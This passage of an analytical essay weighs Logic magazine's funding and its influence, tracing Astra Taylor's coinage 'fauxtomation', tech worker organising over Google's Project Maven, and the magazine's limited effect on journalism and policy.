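| Omidyar Network | Funder of the relaunch, amount unknown | Current funder in June 2024 | Grants for 2022–2023 and 2024–2026 |

Most of the figures come from the funders or recipients themselves. Data & Society lists its donors by year. The source for AI Now's 2024 funders is InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog's website, but Ford Foundation also features Sarah Myers West, one of AI Now's directors, in a series about leaders of organisations it funds.

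In December 2022, Abdurahman and Wang contrasted Logic's reliance on subscriptions with this kind of funding. Their claim was about the founders' magazine, and was roughly true of it. But their statement didn't mention that the Ford Foundation had approved the first $200,000 for the relaunch that November, for a period beginning in October.

Abdurahman and Wang said they wanted a bigger budget because Logic's lack of money made it hard to publish more people who were poor or historically marginalised, particularly Black, trans, disabled and queer writers of colour. Many of Logic's contributors were experts in fields other than writing and needed a lot of editors' time, whereas a newspaper like The Guardian can call on trained writers.

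The sums fit that explanation. Ford's and MacArthur's grants come to $765,000. If Logic(s) paid for all twenty-five pieces in an issue at the rates it advertised, four issues would cost between $120,000 and $400,000 in writers' fees, before editing, design, translation or printing. Not all of the foundation money went on the magazine, since MacArthur's $15,000 was for "Calling the Conjurers", a symposium in Toronto on technology and Black life.

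The magazine seems to have kept its independence despite this. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Palestinian Journalist Fellowship*, a notice from a research group that worked with Logic(s), describes it as having "full editorial independence" within Columbia. A partner's publicity isn't strong evidence, but the magazine also published its case against state-centred reform while living on grants from large, respectable foundations. The founders' independence depended on editors who could afford to work for nothing, which limits who gets to be an editor.

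The bigger risk was probably that the money would stop, or that somebody else would control it. In July 2024 the Ford Foundation approved a second grant to Columbia University for Logic(s), running until September 2026. By about November 2025 the magazine had left Columbia, with most of a year still to go on the grant. Ford's entry doesn't show whether any unspent money followed it. Ford seems to have expected the arrangement to last longer than it did, which fits the editors' description of a narrow escape better than it fits a project ending on schedule.

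The institutes have had longer to work out rules about money. AI Now Institute says that its funding comes from foundations, generally isn't earmarked for specific projects and doesn't dictate its findings. But the MacArthur Foundation announced its $2 million as support for AI Now's work on national security and AI, which steers the choice of subject, though not necessarily the conclusions. Data & Society promises in *Our Supporters* to refuse money that would interfere with its research, but it has been less strict than AI Now about where its money comes from. The only donors it lists for 2013, the year danah boyd announced the institute, are Microsoft and its research arm, and Microsoft was still giving in 2017.

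When Data & Society published Weigel's report on Amazon, its donors included Omidyar Network and Luminate, both organisations of eBay's founder, Omidyar. He was therefore helping to fund an institute that was criticising eBay's biggest competitor. There is no sign that this affected the report. Weigel has said that shoppers mostly preferred Amazon's way of listing products to eBay's, which one wouldn't expect from someone writing for a sponsor.

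Organizations that share funders do not necessarily share a politics. In 2026 Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network and seven other foundations began making grants through a joint fund, Humanity AI. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, AI Now got $500,000, and $3 million went to a project led by Data & Society that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how communities can have a say over AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, a leading institution of the American foreign-policy establishment, also got $500,000. Logic(s), which was by then asking its readers for donations, was not among the recipients named.

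## Logic's influence on vocabulary, journalism and policy

Logic's clearest influence outside its own pages is the word "fauxtomation", which scholars and reporters still use. There is much less evidence that the magazine helped tech workers to organise or improved technology journalism, and almost none that it affected policy.

### Where "fauxtomation" came from

The writer and film-maker Astra Taylor proposed the word in *The Automation Charade* (2018), an essay in Logic's fifth issue, *Failure*. Her main example was McDonald's. When fast-food workers went on strike in 2013 for $15 an hour, a conservative think tank took out a full-page newspaper advertisement warning that higher wages would mean more machines. A few years later McDonald's announced touchscreen kiosks, and Ed Rensi, its former chief executive, wrote that such warnings had come true. Taylor watched the company's promotional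 video and noticed how much of the work people still did. Customers entered their own orders, unpaid, while employees stood by and carried meals to the tables.

Taylor took her explanation from socialist feminists, who argue that capitalism depends on work that it hides and refuses to pay for, such as housework. She cited Ruth Cowan's study of household technology, which found that irons and vacuum cleaners gave women more to do, partly because standards of cleanliness rose. Taylor saw something similar in social media. *The Automation Charade* describes the people, many of them in the Philippines or India, who look at beheadings and animal torture to keep them out of users' feeds, a job that users assume algorithms do.

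Taylor had used the word "fauxtomation" before she wrote for Logic. *Fauxtomation*, a blog post from June 2017, traced it to her Twitter account five days earlier and applied it to Eatsa, a San Francisco restaurant where about five people prepared the food behind a wall of automated cubbies. The communications scholar Lilly Irani had written about the same idea in 2016, calling it "human-fueled automation." *FAUXTOMATION*, an online project that took its title from Taylor's word, lists a July 2018 Guardian story on "pseudo-AI" among its references. Logic's contribution was to give Taylor room to develop the pun into an argument that scholars could cite.

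By December 2018, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) had already given Taylor a paragraph in its section on hidden labour. It repeated the McDonald's example and added that the company's flagship restaurant in Chicago had reopened with more employees after installing kiosks. The citation of Taylor is the only reference to Logic in the report's 234 endnotes. The paragraph follows a longer discussion of Irani's work and a United Nations survey of 3,500 online pieceworkers, so AI Now would probably have covered hidden labour without Taylor. AI Now took her term and her argument that employers use the threat of automation to weaken workers.

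Academic writers have kept using the word. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection of essays, credits Taylor with coining it. *Performing Automation* (Pendergrast, 2022) cites the Logic essay. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots, mentions the word in a review of earlier research. The essay has done well for one published in a small magazine, though a mention in a literature review doesn't mean that Taylor changed anyone's mind.

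Outside universities, people who use the word tend not to mention Logic, and some don't mention Taylor either. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* (2024) uses it in the subtitle and quotes a definition from Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, but mentions neither Taylor nor Logic. Raicu's colleagues at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics credited Taylor in their summary of the article, which has the same title, and the Computer History Museum's *Mining More Than Data* also credits her. Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks* is unusual in naming the magazine. It uses the word to discuss Joanne McNeil's novel *Wrong Way*, in which a supposedly driverless car has a driver hidden inside.

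The word also lost some of its meaning as it spread. Raicu uses it for companies that hide workers behind a machine. Taylor meant that too, but she was at least as interested in the unpaid work that companies push onto customers. Kate Crawford, AI Now's co-founder, kept the second sense in her book *Atlas of AI*, where self-checkout tills are an example. Most other writers dropped it, along with the feminist theory behind it, and mainly kept the idea of hidden workers, which other people had already been describing.

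### Hidden work and exaggerated automation

Taylor claimed both that automation hides human work and that its promoters exaggerate it. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, for example, let customers take goods and leave without visiting a till. The news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 workers in India had trained the software and checked sales, making as many as 700 reviews for every 1,000 transactions. Amazon told Scientific American that the number of workers was far lower, but it didn't deny using them. Several years earlier, a company called x.ai sold an automated assistant for scheduling meetings, but human trainers reviewed almost all the emails it received.

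But hidden workers don't prove that automation is fake. Raicu pointed out that some companies use them only until the software improves, and in many cases it has. AI can now schedule a meeting without a hidden worker's help. Even where these workers remain, a thousand reviewers abroad might replace a larger number of cashiers.

Taylor was careful about the second claim in places. In her closing paragraphs, which e-flux's *The Rise of the Robots Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* reproduced, she accepted that AI put "a whole new range of jobs at risk". She objected mainly to talk of robots taking jobs, because it hides the owners who invest in robots to weaken or replace workers. She wanted a federal job guarantee, a shorter working week and collective ownership of the robots, which would be pointless if the robots didn't work. Still, she wrote of a "myth of human obsolescence", and e-flux's editors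 took her main point to be that predictions of mass automation were overblown.

That point looks weaker in 2026, though the evidence is mixed. In the Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026) that AI automation was reducing headcounts across the technology industry, but this is only one employee's impression. Fortune also reported that demand for radiologists was growing fast, a decade after a famous AI researcher had called them obsolete.

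Taylor's argument about how employers use automation has lasted better. According to a Fortune headline in May 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for unrelated layoffs. Employers can exaggerate what automation has done to jobs even when the technology is impressive.

Other organizations have also influenced Logic's vocabulary. In 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown's law school announced that it would stop using the term "artificial intelligence", partly because the term obscures the people who build and use the technology. Logic(s) later took up the objection, which resembles Taylor's complaint about robots taking jobs, but almost everyone else still uses the term.

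### Tech workers and Project Maven

Tarnoff's best-documented contribution to tech worker organising was an interview in Jacobin. In 2017 Google had agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Nearly five thousand employees signed a petition against the contract and dozens resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A few days later Tarnoff interviewed one of the campaign's leaders, identified by the pseudonym Kim, in *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*.

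The interview came out too late to help the workers win, but it may have helped others copy them. The Tech Workers Coalition, a volunteer group founded in 2014, made it the lead item in *Issue 3* of its newsletter, on June 8. The editors quoted Kim's reply to the argument that if one company's workers refuse to build something, another company will build it anyway. Kim thought a refusal at one company gives workers elsewhere the confidence to refuse too.

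Something like this did happen within about a month, when employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters against their companies' contracts with immigration agencies. But they could have learned about Maven from any major newspaper. The newsletter shows that organisers were reading Tarnoff, although it credits Jacobin, not Logic.

Logic's own main work on the subject was a long history by Tarnoff, in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, which the magazine also sold as a pamphlet for readers to print and hand out. His explanation goes roughly like this:

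1. Between 2014 and 2017, five thousand of Silicon Valley's subcontracted service workers, such as guards and cafeteria staff, joined unions. Some engineers helped them, learned how to organise and began to see themselves as workers too.
2. After the 2016 election, technology executives who had condemned Trump went to meet him. Many employees concluded that their bosses didn't share their values, and nearly 3,000 people signed a pledge not to build a registry of Muslims.
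3. Google's staff could find one another through thousands of internal mailing lists. Engineers were also expensive to replace, so managers feared their unhappiness even when nobody went on strike.

By November 2018 more than twenty thousand Google employees and contractors were ready to walk out over the company's handling of sexual harassment.

Tarnoff doesn't credit Logic with any part in this rise. Modesty may be part of the reason, but the Tech Workers Coalition is older than the magazine and was already encouraging engineers to think of themselves as workers. AI Now has a better claim to a role, since Whittaker and colleagues disclose in their endnotes that Meredith Whittaker was one of the walkout's eight core organisers.

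The most direct evidence of Logic's influence comes from Xiaowei Wang. In a conversation with the editors of Reboot, the technology newsletter, Tarnoff said that neither publication was an organising project. Wang disagreed, and mentioned knowing of people who had started organising at work because they read an article in Logic. Wang named no person, workplace or article, and a founder has an obvious reason to believe such stories. A few readers probably did start organising after reading Logic, but most of its readers are presumably sympathetic already, so the article may only have given them a final push.

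The movement has since lost ground at Google. Fortune reported in May 2026 that the company had agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a protest letter at first, and about a thousand eventually did, a fifth of the number in 2018. Google's managers told staff they were proud to work with the military. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told the magazine that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network.

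As Tarnoff had recognized, Google's employees were strong when they were hard to replace and could easily talk to one another. His analysis has held up well, but it also suggests that a magazine could do little, since no article could restore either condition.

### Reporters and scholars

By late 2021, Tarnoff thought technology reporting had greatly improved, and he credited the techlash. The change seems to have started well before that. In a 2016 Columbia Journalism Review report based on twenty-five interviews with journalists, critics and other writers, Sara M. Watson already described a critical turn in coverage. She identified two turning points. The first was the iPhone in 2007, because readers who used a smartphone all day could tell that uncritical praise was wrong. The second was Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in 2013, which forced reporters to ask how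 far technology companies were involved. Watson also found that The Baffler had attacked Wired magazine in 1994 as an apologist for the new information economy.

A series of scandals followed. For 2018 alone, Whittaker and colleagues list Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data to try to manipulate elections, a huge data breach at Facebook, accusations that the company had incited ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, and masses of fake Russian accounts. These events would have made reporters more suspicious even if they had never heard of Logic. Any further effect from the magazine would be very hard to detect.

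Reporters also influenced Logic. Taylor's passage on content moderators relies on a 2017 documentary by Adrian Chen and Ciarán Cassidy. Bloomberg had exposed x.ai's hidden workers in 2016, before Logic's first issue. The founders had good reporting to draw on from the start, though their complaint about shallow journalism may have been right about the average article.

The best evidence of Logic's influence on journalism would be reporters saying that it changed how they work, but such statements are scarce. The closest example is the newsletter Reboot. According to Wang, its editor, Jasmine Sun, introduces it to people as a less academic version of Logic, and Sun was in the conversation when Wang said this. This shows real influence, but on a newsletter with similar interests rather than on a newspaper.

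"Less academic" is a fair description. Tarnoff acknowledged in the same conversation that many of Logic's contributors were academics, since they have more time than most people to develop expertise and write, and he said he wasn't proud of it. This may help explain why the magazine's influence is easiest to find in scholarship, since its writers and readers overlap with the people who write academic papers. Scholars also have to cite what they read and reporters don't, so the evidence probably understates Logic's effect on journalism compared with its effect on research.

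Even in scholarship, though, the documented influence depends heavily on Taylor. The historian Mar Hicks also wrote for the "Failure" issue, on how sexism helped destroy British computing. Whittaker and colleagues mention Hicks's work on discrimination in their report a few months later but don't cite the Logic article. Hicks, like Taylor, had a reputation independent of the magazine.

### Policy

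There is very little evidence that Logic shaped policy. No government report, legislative hearing or regulator's document appears to cite Logic or Logic(s), though officials rarely cite magazines, and a legislator's aide could have read Logic without leaving any record.

Logic's most plausible route to influencing policy was AI Now's 2018 report, whose intended readers included officials. Two of its recommendations resemble Taylor's concerns. The report called for a full account of the labour behind AI systems, including the work of content moderators and data labellers, and for agencies to apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI. Neither recommendation uses the word "fauxtomation" or mentions Taylor. The report's discussion of AI's supply chain relies instead on Crawford's own study, with Vladan Joler, of everything needed to make and run an Amazon Echo. Logic would therefore have had little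 influence on an official who followed these recommendations.

The Logic(s) article on child-welfare software is a good test case because an official could have used it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses the software to score reports of possible child neglect. Staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate a family. The article examines choices built into the software.

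Logic(s) would have a weak claim to the credit if the county abandoned the software. The US Justice Department was already looking into concerns that the software might discriminate against disabled people, the Associated Press reported in January 2023. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks had criticised it in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, which AI Now cited that year. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had obtained the data behind the article, could also take its findings directly to a court or a regulator.

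The institutes have much more direct ways to reach government. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, brought in Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now as advisers on AI. Janet Haven, Data & Society's executive director, served on the committee that advises the president on AI. AI Now had also written a guide for public agencies on assessing their algorithms, and had studied five sets of court cases over government software so that other lawyers could learn from them. An advisory post shows access but not necessarily influence, since agencies can ignore their advisers. But it gives researchers a place to start looking for an effect, and Logic's record has no similar starting point.

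Logic(s)'s editors might reply that this is the wrong test. They published the Allegheny article in an issue that rejected the idea that policy belongs to the state, so a citation in a federal report was never their main aim. That defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up any claim that the magazine shaped government policy.
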